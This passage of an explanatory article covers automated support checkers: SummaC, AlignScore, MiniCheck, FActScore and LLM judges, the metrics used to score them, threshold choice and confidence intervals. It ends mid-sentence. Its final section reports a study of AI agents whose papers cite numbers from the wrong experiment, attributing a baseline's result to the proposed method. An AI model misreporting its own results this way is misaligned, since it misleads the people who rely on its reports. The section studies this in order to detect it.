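# Measuring and testing automated checkers that decide whether a source supports a claim

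## What does a support checker decide, and how does it decide?

A support checker is an automatic system that decides whether a source supports a claim. The source can be a news article, a web page, a table or a single quoted sentence. Researchers and developers use these checkers to find invented material in machine-written summaries, to test the citations in a chatbot's answer, and to grade research reports that have too many references for a person to check. People can do the same work, but they are slow and must be paid. For *FActScore*, a study of machine-written biographies, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check each text of roughly 110 to 155 words.

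A small invented example shows what the task involves.

> Source: "The trial enrolled 412 adults with high blood pressure. After 12 weeks, systolic pressure was 6 mmHg lower with the drug than with placebo. The trial was too short to assess strokes."
>
> Claim A: "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks."
>
> Claim B: "The drug prevents strokes."

The source supports claim A because its second sentence contains everything in the claim. It does not support claim B, because its only information about strokes is that the trial could not assess them.

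### Support, truth and relevance

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this intuition into a formal standard called "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS). A claim s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to P, s". For example, if a trial report says only that a drug lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo, the claim that it did so passes the test, but the claim that the drug prevents strokes fails.

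The test only works on a claim with a clear meaning. A reader can't check "It prevents strokes" against a source without knowing what "it" refers to. Under AIS, an annotator therefore judges the claim's meaning in context, as if someone had rewritten it to stand alone. Rashkin and colleagues accordingly split the human task into two stages. Annotators first saw the machine's output without the source and answered whether they understood all of it. They then saw the source and answered whether it fully supported all of the information in the output. Hiding the source at first mattered because readers tend to overlook vague wording when they can use the source to work out what it means. A claim failed if it had misleading phrasing, missing context or a slightly altered detail.

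Judging a claim from "the source alone" still allows the reader to make some inferences. In one AIS example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. The claim that he was 25 when it came out passes because a reader can work out his age from the two dates, although the passage never states it. In a harder example, the source lists the running times of three films and the claim gives the total for "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy. Besides doing the easy addition, the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. People can reasonably differ on how much of this background knowledge to allow, which is one reason Rashkin and colleagues collected five judgements per item and used the majority.

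Support is different from truth. If a larger trial later shows that the drug prevents strokes, claim B is true, but the short trial report still does not support it. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes a summary with correct facts from outside the document as accurate but inconsistent. A source that is wrong or out of date can also support a false claim. AIS leaves source quality to a separate assessment.

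Nor is support the same as relevance. Claim B is squarely on the topic of the source, which even mentions strokes. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the two properties separately in cited research reports from 14 language models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the cited page was on the right topic for 93.7% of the citations they checked, but supported the specific claim for only 47.7%. (They call the second measure factual accuracy. Their checker compares each claim only with the page that the report cites for it, so support is the better word.)

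A verdict also depends on which text counts as the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. When only the quotations counted as the source, 37.1% of the claims from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were fully supported. The figure rose to 85.1% when a checker could look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that the model had received. The guidelines therefore supported most of the claims, but a reader with only the quotations could not have confirmed this.

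### Two labels, three labels or partial support

The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and unsupported. Natural language inference (NLI), an older task in language processing, has three labels, for whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In the example, the source entails claim A and neither entails nor contradicts claim B. It would contradict the claim that pressure after 12 weeks was higher with the drug than with placebo.

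The neutral and contradiction labels both mean that the source doesn't support the claim, and many checkers merge them. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers, does so partly because contradictions are rare in its test data. Merging the labels seems to have little effect on accuracy. When Laban and colleagues gave their checker the contradiction score alongside the entailment score, results improved slightly with two underlying NLI models and fell slightly with the best one. But a merged label doesn't show whether the writer added something to the source or contradicted it, which an editor may well want to know.

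Partial support is more contentious. A source might establish only the first half of the claim "The drug lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo over 12 weeks and prevents strokes." Under AIS this claim is unsupported because the source does not establish all of it, while a scheme with a partial label gives credit for the first half. Zhang and colleagues used four labels (fully supported, partially supported, not supported, contradicted). Their results depend heavily on whether partial support counts. Of 645 claims from Claude Opus 5 with at least one verbatim quotation, 37.8% were fully supported and 99.7% were at least partially supported. In one typical case, the claim was that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", and the quotation covered the aspirin but not when to start it.

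Min and colleagues object to partial labels because their definition is subjective and annotators may disagree about them. A detailed rubric seems to reduce this problem. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people sorted 70 claims into full support, partial support and neither, and agreed on 91.4% of them. But both had co-written the paper and knew the scheme well, so less practised annotators might agree less often.

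Once each claim has a two-way gold label (the reference verdict, normally from people), a checker's verdict has four possible outcomes.

| Gold label | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (claim A) | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| Unsupported (claim B) | false acceptance | correct rejection |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Many papers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two rates. A checker that accepts everything is useless, but it has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of zero, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

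### Scoring pairs of sentences

The first main design uses an existing NLI model. Early attempts gave the model a whole document and a whole summary, with poor results. Laban and colleagues traced these results to a mismatch in length, since NLI models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences. In their example, an NLI model gave a 0.91 probability that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence.

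SummaC splits the document and the summary into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair of one document sentence and one summary sentence. The entailment probabilities for the same document and summary are as follows.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
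| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The basic version of SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, which is the strongest support that any one document sentence gives to that summary sentence. It then averages these values. If E_ij is the entailment probability for document sentence i and summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, the score is

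score = (1/N) × Σ_j max_i E_ij

or 0.67 here. Without the third summary sentence it would be 0.985.

The column maxima expose the bad sentence, but averaging them hides much of the problem. A score of 0.67 suggests a moderately good summary, even though the summary fails under a whole-claim standard. Taking the highest value also makes the result depend on a single number, which may be an outlier. A second version of SummaC therefore sorts all the values in a column into a histogram and uses a small trained layer to turn the histogram into a score. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4% across six sets of labelled summaries.

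Both versions can miss support that is spread across several sentences of the source. Take the claim "In a trial of 412 adults, the drug lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo". The source gives the number of adults in one sentence and the effect in another, so no single pair of sentences contains the full evidence. Laban and colleagues recognised this problem and tried blocks of two sentences, which performed about as well as single sentences. Larger blocks would capture more of these cases, but they would also move back towards the long inputs that caused the original trouble.

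### Training a small model for the task

Another approach is to train a model specifically to judge support, such as AlignScore (2023). According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), its developers trained RoBERTa, a language model small by current standards, on data from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and scores each sentence of the text under review against every chunk. It then averages each sentence's best score. The whole trial example would fit in one chunk, so the claim about 412 adults no longer poses a structural problem.

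Whether the model makes use of the extra text is another matter. *MiniCheck* argues that earlier specialised checkers often failed to consider every fact in a claim and struggled to reason across several sentences. Its remedy is training data that a model cannot fit without doing both. Since labelled examples of this kind were scarce, language models wrote them. One of the two methods starts from a claim and builds documents around it:

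1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all of these sentences. The passage and the claim form a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes a new passage with one sentence of a pair left out. If a further GPT-4 check confirms that the remaining material no longer establishes the fact, the new passage and the claim form an unsupported example.
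5. The procedure recombines the facts into smaller claims and pairs these with the same passages, so that one claim appears with support in one passage and without it in another.

Suppose the fact is that systolic pressure was 6 mmHg lower with the drug than with placebo. One sentence might give an average of 138 mmHg in the drug group, and the other an average of 144 mmHg in the placebo group. A passage with both sentences supports the fact, but a passage with only the first does not, even though it is on the same topic and contains many of the same words. A model that relied on shared vocabulary would get many such pairs wrong in training.

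The other method starts with real documents, so that the training texts are more like those a checker will be used on. It divides each document into three chunks and has GPT-4 summarise each chunk in one sentence. It then deletes sentences from each chunk one at a time, each time relabelling which facts in the summary sentence the remaining text supports. It also pairs each summary sentence with the other two chunks, which may contain the same information in a less direct form.

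These methods yielded about 14,000 examples, to which the developers added 21,000 difficult ones from an existing NLI collection. The largest MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labelled datasets. AlignScore scored 70.4%. GPT-4 scored 75.3% but cost more than 400 times as much to run as MiniCheck. The comparison with GPT-4 is now dated, but the results showed that the choice of training examples can matter more than model size, since an 11-billion-parameter model trained on far more NLI data scored only 61.0%. Language models labelled the synthetic examples, so a checker trained on them can learn those models' systematic errors.

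### Prompting a language model with a rubric

The third design, which researchers call an LLM judge, needs no special training. A developer gives a general language model the claim, the source and written instructions, and the model returns a verdict. The verdict depends heavily on the instructions, and Zhang and colleagues published theirs in full.

Their judge receives the clinical question, one sentence from the answer and the quotation attached to it. The rubric allows only the quotation as evidence. The judge may use the question to establish what the claim is about, such as which patient, but not as support. It first writes brief reasoning, then copies out the words in the quotation that support the claim (or writes a marker for "nothing found"), and finally gives one of the four labels. If it finds less than full support, it also names the type of shortfall: a point missing from the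 quotation, a recommendation made stronger, a patient group made wider, or an association turned into a cause. If the quotation contradicts any point, the judge labels the whole claim contradicted. When two labels fit equally well, it chooses the one that gives the claim less credit.

For claim B, a judge that followed this rubric would find no supporting words to copy and would return "not supported", with a missing point as the shortfall. The design doesn't guarantee this, because the ban on outside knowledge is only an instruction, and the model's training may well have included material on blood pressure and strokes.

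Zhang and colleagues tested the judge, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by comparing its labels with those of the two human annotators on the same 70 claims. It agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of the claims and with the other on 88.6%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Both annotators found full support for all 30 claims that the judge had labelled fully supported, and each also found full support for a few claims where the judge had found less, so the judge erred towards strictness on this sample. But the judge accepted only 30 claims, so the comparison could easily have missed a false acceptance rate of several per cent among accepted claims.

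### Splitting claims and combining verdicts

Machine-written sentences often carry several pieces of information at once. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 per sentence in biographies from ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their answer was to make the atomic fact the unit of judgement. FActScore splits a text into atomic facts, gives each a two-way label against a chosen knowledge source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share with support:

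f(y) = (number of facts in y that the source supports) / (number of facts in y)

where y is the text. The score for a language model is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that it does not decline to answer. In the human evaluation, ChatGPT (the 2023 version) scored 58.3%.

The method splits the joint claim about blood pressure and strokes into claims A and B, gives it a score of 50% and shows which half failed. The formula assumes that support for each fact is beyond debate, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. Min and colleagues set out these assumptions, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats them. Equal weight is the hardest to accept in medicine, where an invented claim about strokes matters far more than a misstated number of participants. A model can also raise its score by writing less, because FActScore does not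 penalise omissions.

Splitting a claim into facts helps locate an error, but it is less clear whether it makes the verdict on the whole claim more accurate. *MiniCheck* tested several checkers with and without splitting, accepting a claim only if all its facts passed. With splitting, GPT-4 gained 0.3 points of balanced accuracy, the largest MiniCheck model lost 1.4 and one version of SummaC lost 3.3. The cost rose by a factor of two to four. Rewriting each sentence to stand alone before the check also did not help on these datasets, possibly because the documents already made clear what the pronouns referred to.

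Any checker that divides the source or the claim has to put the pieces back together, and designs differ in how they do so.

| Checker | Across parts of the source | Across parts of the claim or text |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, basic version | best single sentence | average over sentences |
| AlignScore | best single chunk | average over sentences |
| MiniCheck | best single document | none (takes the sentence whole) |
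| FActScore | the knowledge source as a whole | share of facts with support |
| Judge of Zhang and colleagues | all quotations together | none (every point needs support) |

These rules affect the error rates even when the underlying model stays the same. A checker might wrongly accept an unsupported claim 1% of the time when it compares the claim with one passage. If the source has 50 passages, any one of them is enough for acceptance and the errors are independent, the chance of a false acceptance is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Real errors are not independent, so this figure is too high, but a longer source does give an unsupported claim more chances to pass. Requiring every fact in a claim to pass makes acceptance less likely, even for supported claims. If errors are again independent, a checker that accepts 95% of supported facts will accept a supported claim with four facts only about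 81% of the time.

### Where the threshold enters

SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for accepting a claim. Suppose a checker gives claim A 0.93 and claim B 0.58, perhaps because B shares the word "strokes" with the source. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker accepts both claims. At 0.7 it accepts only A, and at 0.95 it rejects both. Raising the threshold never adds false acceptances and never removes false rejections, so TNR tends to rise and TPR tends to fall.

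Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using held-out labelled examples. *MiniCheck* fixes the threshold at 0.5 in advance, on the grounds that someone applying a checker to new material usually has no labels to tune it with. It also reports that most checkers give scores close to the extremes, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

An LLM judge that returns a label also has a threshold, set by the wording of its instructions. An instruction to fail claims in close cases sets it high, and one to pass partially supported claims sets it very low. In the evaluation by Onweller and colleagues, a claim passes if its facts are "supported or consistent" with the cited page and fails if they are contradicted, absent or uncertain. A judge could follow this rule and either pass or fail claim B, because the trial report contains nothing inconsistent with the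 drug preventing strokes but also no evidence that it does.

### Where the verdicts go

Published evaluations from 2026 still use more than one of these designs. Zhang and colleagues and Onweller and colleagues use LLM judges, while VeriCite, a system for medical answers, checks citations sentence by sentence with an NLI model. All three turn the verdicts into percentages that readers use to compare language models. Onweller and colleagues also found that as they raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed the support check fell from 79% to 17%, which they attribute to information overload. That explanation depends on the checker being equally accurate for reports produced at both limits.

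Checkers also serve as filters. In step 4 of the MiniCheck procedure, for example, GPT-4's verdict determines which passages enter the training set. A false acceptance in an evaluation shifts an average slightly, but in a filter it lets a bad item through, and whoever uses the output may never see the verdict. Since at least 2018, developers have also used checkers as part of the reward when training summarisation models.

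## Which numbers show whether a checker can say no?

A checker that filters text or supplies a reward is useful only if it rejects unsupported claims. Its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the gold labels, may be a poor measure of this. When most claims in a test set are supported, a checker can be highly accurate and reject almost nothing.

### High accuracy with few correct rejections

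Suppose that 925 of 1,000 claims are supported, a base rate of 92.5%. A checker with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 24% gives these verdicts:

| Gold label | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 888 (correct acceptances, CA) | 37 (false rejections, FR) | 925 |
| Unsupported | 57 (false acceptances, FA) | 18 (correct rejections, CR) | 75 |
| Total | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

With N for the number of claims, its accuracy is

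accuracy = (CA + CR) / N = (888 + 18) / 1,000 = 90.6%

A program that accepted every claim without reading the source would score higher, at 92.5%. Only 18 of the checker's 55 rejections are right, so an editor who followed them up would find that about two in three of the rejected claims were supported. The checker is also a weak filter, since unsupported claims make up 7.5% of its input and 6.0% (57 of 945) of what it accepts.

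A good reason to report both TPR and TNR is that together they show the problem immediately. But people who rank checkers usually want one number, and single-number metrics differ in what information they leave out.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2 = (96% + 24%) / 2 = 60%

That is only ten points above the score for always answering yes. Each rate is calculated from only one class of claims, so changing the mix of supported and unsupported claims doesn't change the result, as long as the claims in each class remain equally hard.

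Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing LLM judges because it shows how well a judge preserves differences between the models under evaluation. If x is the true share of supported claims in a model's output, the checker's acceptance rate y is

y = TPR × x + (1 − TNR) × (1 − x)

A true difference Δx between two models therefore appears as

Δy = (TPR + TNR − 1) × Δx

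The multiplier is called Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. In the example it is 0.20. If 95% of one model's claims are supported and 85% of another's, the checker accepts 95% and 93% of them, so a ten-point difference shrinks to two. (Anyone who knows both rates can try to reverse the calculation.)

The choice of measure can decide which checker a developer picks. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% against 81%). In 100,000 simulated choices between three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that was best at ranking models in 75% of cases, against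 68% when choosing by accuracy. However, the simulation drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, which includes many judges worse than guessing, so the advantage may well be smaller among real judges.

Balanced accuracy does not show which error a checker makes. A checker with a TPR of 24% and a TNR of 96% also scores 60%, but on the 1,000 claims it would reject 703 supported ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a company's report on its own system, contains a milder example. The system combines the answers of three models. On a sample of 2,992 claims, its TPR was 2.7 points higher than that of its strictest component model, and its TNR was 2.0 points lower. Neither difference looked like chance, but they nearly cancelled out, so balanced accuracy could not distinguish the system from that model.

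### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement p_o between checker and gold labels with the agreement p_e that one would expect by chance, given how often each of them says yes:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, p_o is the accuracy, 0.906. The checker accepts 94.5% of claims and the gold labels accept 92.5%, so

p_e = 0.945 × 0.925 + 0.055 × 0.075 = 0.878

κ = (0.906 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.23

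A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A checker that always says yes scores 0, so kappa gives a far better warning than accuracy. But kappa changes with the base rate. If 99% of the claims were supported, a checker with the same TPR and TNR would have a kappa of only 0.08. Collot and colleagues also object that kappa was designed for two raters of equal standing, whereas gold labels are supposed to be the truth.

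Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges for *Reliability without Validity*, the largest comparison of raw agreement with kappa. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot responses, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with the human label 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. The task was to say which response people preferred, not whether a source supported a claim, so these figures don't show how well the same models would check sources.

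Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap either. Norman and colleagues estimate it at about one third on MT-Bench, and correcting 84.9% for that gives a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their raw agreement excludes every comparison that the human called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them. They also had to repair another test set, RewardBench, because its standard loader always put the preferred response first. This made every gold label the same, and kappa is then zero for every judge, however good. Kappa would also be zero for every checker tested only on supported claims.

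### F1 and the pass-rate gap

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class of verdict. For accepted claims, precision is the share that are supported (888/945, or 94.0%) and recall is the TPR. The formulas for the two classes simplify to

F1 (accepted) = 2CA / (2CA + FA + FR) = 0.95

F1 (rejected) = 2CR / (2CR + FA + FR) = 0.28

The first formula leaves out correct rejections, and always saying yes would raise the score to 0.96. If a paper reports only "F1", that number may therefore have almost nothing to do with the checker's ability to say no. F1 on the rejected class exposes the weakness but leaves out correct acceptances. Both versions also depend on the base rate. If the TPR and TNR stayed the same but the test had 500 supported and 500 unsupported claims, F1 on the accepted class would drop from 0.95 to 0.71.

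The pass-rate gap is the checker's acceptance rate minus the base rate, which comes to

pass-rate gap = (FA − FR) / N = (57 − 37) / 1,000 = +2.0 points

A positive gap indicates that the checker is lenient, and a negative gap that it is strict. But errors in opposite directions cancel. If the checker wrongly rejected 57 supported claims instead of 37, the gap would be zero, yet the checker would still accept 76% of the unsupported claims. A small gap may also mean that there were few unsupported claims to accept. On the set with 500 supported and 500 unsupported claims, the same checker would have a gap of +36 points.

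Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, report F1 on the accepted class and the pass-rate gap, which they call "pass-rate drift". They had eight LLM judges check the support for 624 citations in a report with deliberate errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores, 0.67 and 0.65, but their false acceptance rates, calculated from the published figures, were about 14% and 2%, and their pass-rate gaps were roughly +8 and −7 points. As a source of reward, GPT-5.4-mini would reward far more bad citations, and GPT-OSS-120B would reject nearly half of the good ones.

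Here is how the example checker compares with always saying yes:

| Measure | Example checker | Always says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0 |
| F1, accepted class | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| F1, rejected class | 0.28 | 0 |
| Pass-rate gap | +2.0 points | +7.5 points |

### The area under the ROC curve

For a checker that returns a score, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the false acceptance rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. *TRUE* (2022), an influential collection of labelled test sets, recommended reporting the AUC.

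AUC does not depend on the base rate, but it doesn't show how well a checker performs at the threshold in use. Suppose a checker gives every supported claim a score of 0.93 and every unsupported claim 0.58. Its AUC is 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 it accepts every claim. AUC also includes thresholds that nobody would use. An LLM judge that returns only a label gives a single point on the ROC plot rather than a curve.

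Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, tested how much this matters with 11 older checkers on nine of the TRUE datasets. He set each checker's threshold on eight datasets and measured accuracy on the ninth. Mean AUC was 73.9 (on a scale of 100) and mean accuracy was 64.0%. The ranking also changed. The checker with the highest AUC came second by accuracy, and the one with the third-highest AUC came first. This change is better evidence than the gap between the two means, because AUC and accuracy aren't on equivalent scales.

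One of his results also shows why accuracy is a weak measure. On a dataset called mnbm, BLEU, a measure of word overlap, had an AUC of 49.3, no better than guessing, but an accuracy of 89.8%, which ranked second. Three other systems had the same accuracy. This is probably because about 90% of the labels in that set are the same and all four systems gave that label every time.

### Choosing a threshold

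The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. In medicine, *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* recommends a threshold that misses few cases when a disease is dangerous or progresses quickly, and one that raises few false alarms when the treatment is risky. For a support checker, a false acceptance might put an invented drug effect into a patient leaflet, while a false rejection might take an editor five minutes to resolve.

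Suppose the example checker has a stricter setting with a TPR of 84% and a TNR of 60%. On the same 1,000 claims, it makes 30 false acceptances and 148 false rejections. The table gives each false rejection a weight of 1 and shows the weighted total of errors for three possible weights of a false acceptance.

| Setting | FA | FR | FA costs 1 | FA costs 3 | FA costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 75 | 0 | **75** | 225 | 750 |
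| Original threshold | 57 | 37 | 94 | **208** | 607 |
| Stricter threshold | 30 | 148 | 178 | 238 | **448** |

If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, using no checker does the least harm. The original threshold is best when a false acceptance is between about two and four times as bad as a false rejection, and the stricter threshold is best above that. These results apply to a base rate of 92.5%, so anyone who expects a different mix of claims has to recalculate them.

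If the score is a trustworthy probability p that the claim is supported, there is a shortcut. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA and rejecting has an expected cost of p × C_FR, where C_FA and C_FR are the costs of the two errors. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.9. But a checker's raw score is often not a probability, so a developer would first have to confirm on labelled data that about 90% of claims with a score near 0.9 are supported.

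Collot and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold with the highest J instead. J gives equal weight to a point of TPR and a point of TNR, but a point of TPR affects 9.25 of the 1,000 claims and a point of TNR affects only 0.75. Choosing the threshold this way therefore treats a false acceptance as about 12 times as bad as a false rejection. That ratio may be reasonable for patient leaflets, but whoever sets the threshold should choose it deliberately.

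Whatever the rule for choosing the threshold, it must be applied to different data than the final score. The best threshold for a sample partly fits that sample's chance features, so the score on the same items will be too high. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect in simulated medical studies. Studies of 100 people that picked their own best cut-off overstated sensitivity, the share of true cases found, by an average of 6.4 points. With 500 people, the average was 2.2 points. In a set of mostly supported claims, the TNR would presumably be most prone to this error, because it is calculated from few items.

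Hobbs and Hinson set all their thresholds on a development set, froze the system, and then ran the 29,320 test claims once. How developers divide the data also matters. For four of its datasets, *MiniCheck* kept responses to the same query from appearing in both the validation and the test half. Rewriting an LLM judge's prompt after seeing the test results also spoils the test.

### How many unsupported claims a test needs

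The precision of the TNR depends on the number of unsupported claims, n_u, and not on the size of the whole set. For independent claims its standard error is approximately

SE(TNR) = √(TNR × (1 − TNR) / n_u)

For the example checker, the standard error of the TNR is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 75), or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, is about 16% to 35% for the TNR and 94.5% to 97.1% for the TPR, which is based on 925 claims. Testing another thousand supported claims would narrow only the TPR interval.

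The simple formula breaks down when a checker makes no errors. If it rejects all 60 unsupported claims in a test, the standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. The exact calculation finds the false acceptance rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

If a checker rejects all 60 unsupported claims in a test, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate is still about 5%. When there are no false acceptances, the bound is approximately 3/n_u, where n_u is the number of unsupported claims. To lower the bound to 1%, the checker would have to reject all of about 300 unsupported claims. If 92.5% of claims are supported, someone would have to label about 4,000 claims to find that many.

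Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) on small samples. In simulations with 100 items, it contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer items. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which need only a line or two of code.

Comparisons between checkers need a confidence interval for the difference in their scores. The public leaderboard for LLM-AggreFact ranks checkers by their average balanced accuracy across its datasets, and *Verify with Caution* (2025) notes that several have very similar averages. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 79.51% against 79.45% for the next best, with a 95% interval about two points wide, so its first place is little evidence that it is more accurate.

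When two checkers judge the same claims, however, the comparison can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the difference item by item, because the same items tend to be hard for different checkers and subtracting removes this shared variation. Hobbs and Hinson did so for one of their component models and found a lead of 1.66 points, with an interval from 0.80 to 2.53. Leung and colleagues call their eight judges statistically indistinguishable on support because the separate F1 intervals overlap. Overlap doesn't establish this, since all eight judged the same citations and a paired comparison might have found real differences.

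### Claims from the same document

All these calculations assume that the claims are independent. In practice a test set often has many claims about each document, and a checker that misreads a document may get several of them wrong together. Miller's remedy is to add the correlations within each document to the standard error:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

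Here s_ic is the score on item i from document c, s̄ is the mean score, and n is the number of items. For the TNR, the items would be only the unsupported claims, each scored 1 if the checker rejects it and 0 if not. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing about nine tenths of the sample. Miller advises reporting the number of documents as well as the number of items. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates this kind of analysis.

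The correction isn't enough for a very small test. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the clustered intervals were also too narrow with few items, and if the checker makes no errors, the formula still gives an interval of zero width. Suppose 60 unsupported claims come from six documents, and the checker always gets a document's claims all right or all wrong. The test then contains only six independent results, so after a perfect score the upper bound on the error rate is 39%, not the 5% that 60 independent claims would give. Leung and colleagues' 624 citations all come from one long report on 25 topics. Their intervals treat the citations as independent, so they are probably too narrow, and they don't measure how much results would vary between reports.

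### Different kinds of error

A single TNR also averages over types of error, some much harder to detect than others. A checker might reject 95% of claims that contradict the source but only 20% of claims that add an unsupported detail. Its TNR would be 87.5% if nine tenths of the unsupported claims were contradictions and the rest were added details, but 27.5% if those proportions were reversed. Both figures are correct, but the first would badly mislead a developer whose language model mostly adds details.

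A test should therefore report the rejection rate for each type of error, with the number of claims behind it. Leung and colleagues did part of this for 19 kinds of deliberate edit. Their judges together rejected nearly all the negated claims but only about 86% of those with the subtlest edits, such as a statement credited to the wrong person or a mixture of true and false elements. They edited roughly 60% of the claims, or about 20 per type. Even if one judge rejects all 20 claims of a type, and the claims are independent, the upper bound on its false acceptance rate for that type is still 14%.

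## Do checkers accept more than they should?

LLM judges lean towards yes on some tasks, as is commonly believed, but in recent measurements on source support, checkers erred in both directions. Some accepted more than a third of unsupported claims, while others accepted very few and rejected nearly half of the supported ones.

### Judges that rarely reject

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, report some of the strongest evidence that checkers accept more than they should. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items, and found roughly 7.5% of it invalid. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (TPR) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback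 (TNR). Only 2% of the invalid items were rejected by all 14 judges, and more than a quarter were accepted by all 14. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, at 53.5%, but also the lowest TPR, at 83.8%.

Judging this feedback differs from checking a claim against a source, because the model has to work out what the student wanted the program to do, what it does instead, and whether the advice would fix it. No source text contains the answer, so a false acceptance may only mean that the problem was too hard for the judge. Of the 453 invalid items, 91 mention code that does not appear in the student's program, and so resemble claims that their source doesn't support. The other 362 are incorrect suggestions, and the published rates combine both kinds.

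The prompt may also have encouraged acceptance. It included an example of the expected format, and the only verdict visible in that example is "valid". How much this mattered is unknown.

At least one judge accepted too little. It estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback was valid, while the experts had put the share at 92.8%. This was the largest error in estimating any model's share of valid feedback.

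### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied a task much closer to source support. They used material from a public benchmark in which AI agents run experiments and write papers about them. The claims are numbers in the papers, and the source is the set of result files from the experiments. A number is supported only if a file gives that value for the quantity the paper describes. For example, one paper reports a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the claim is unsupported because the value comes from a run of the baseline method.

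Annotators gave 256 numbers from 18 submissions one of four labels:
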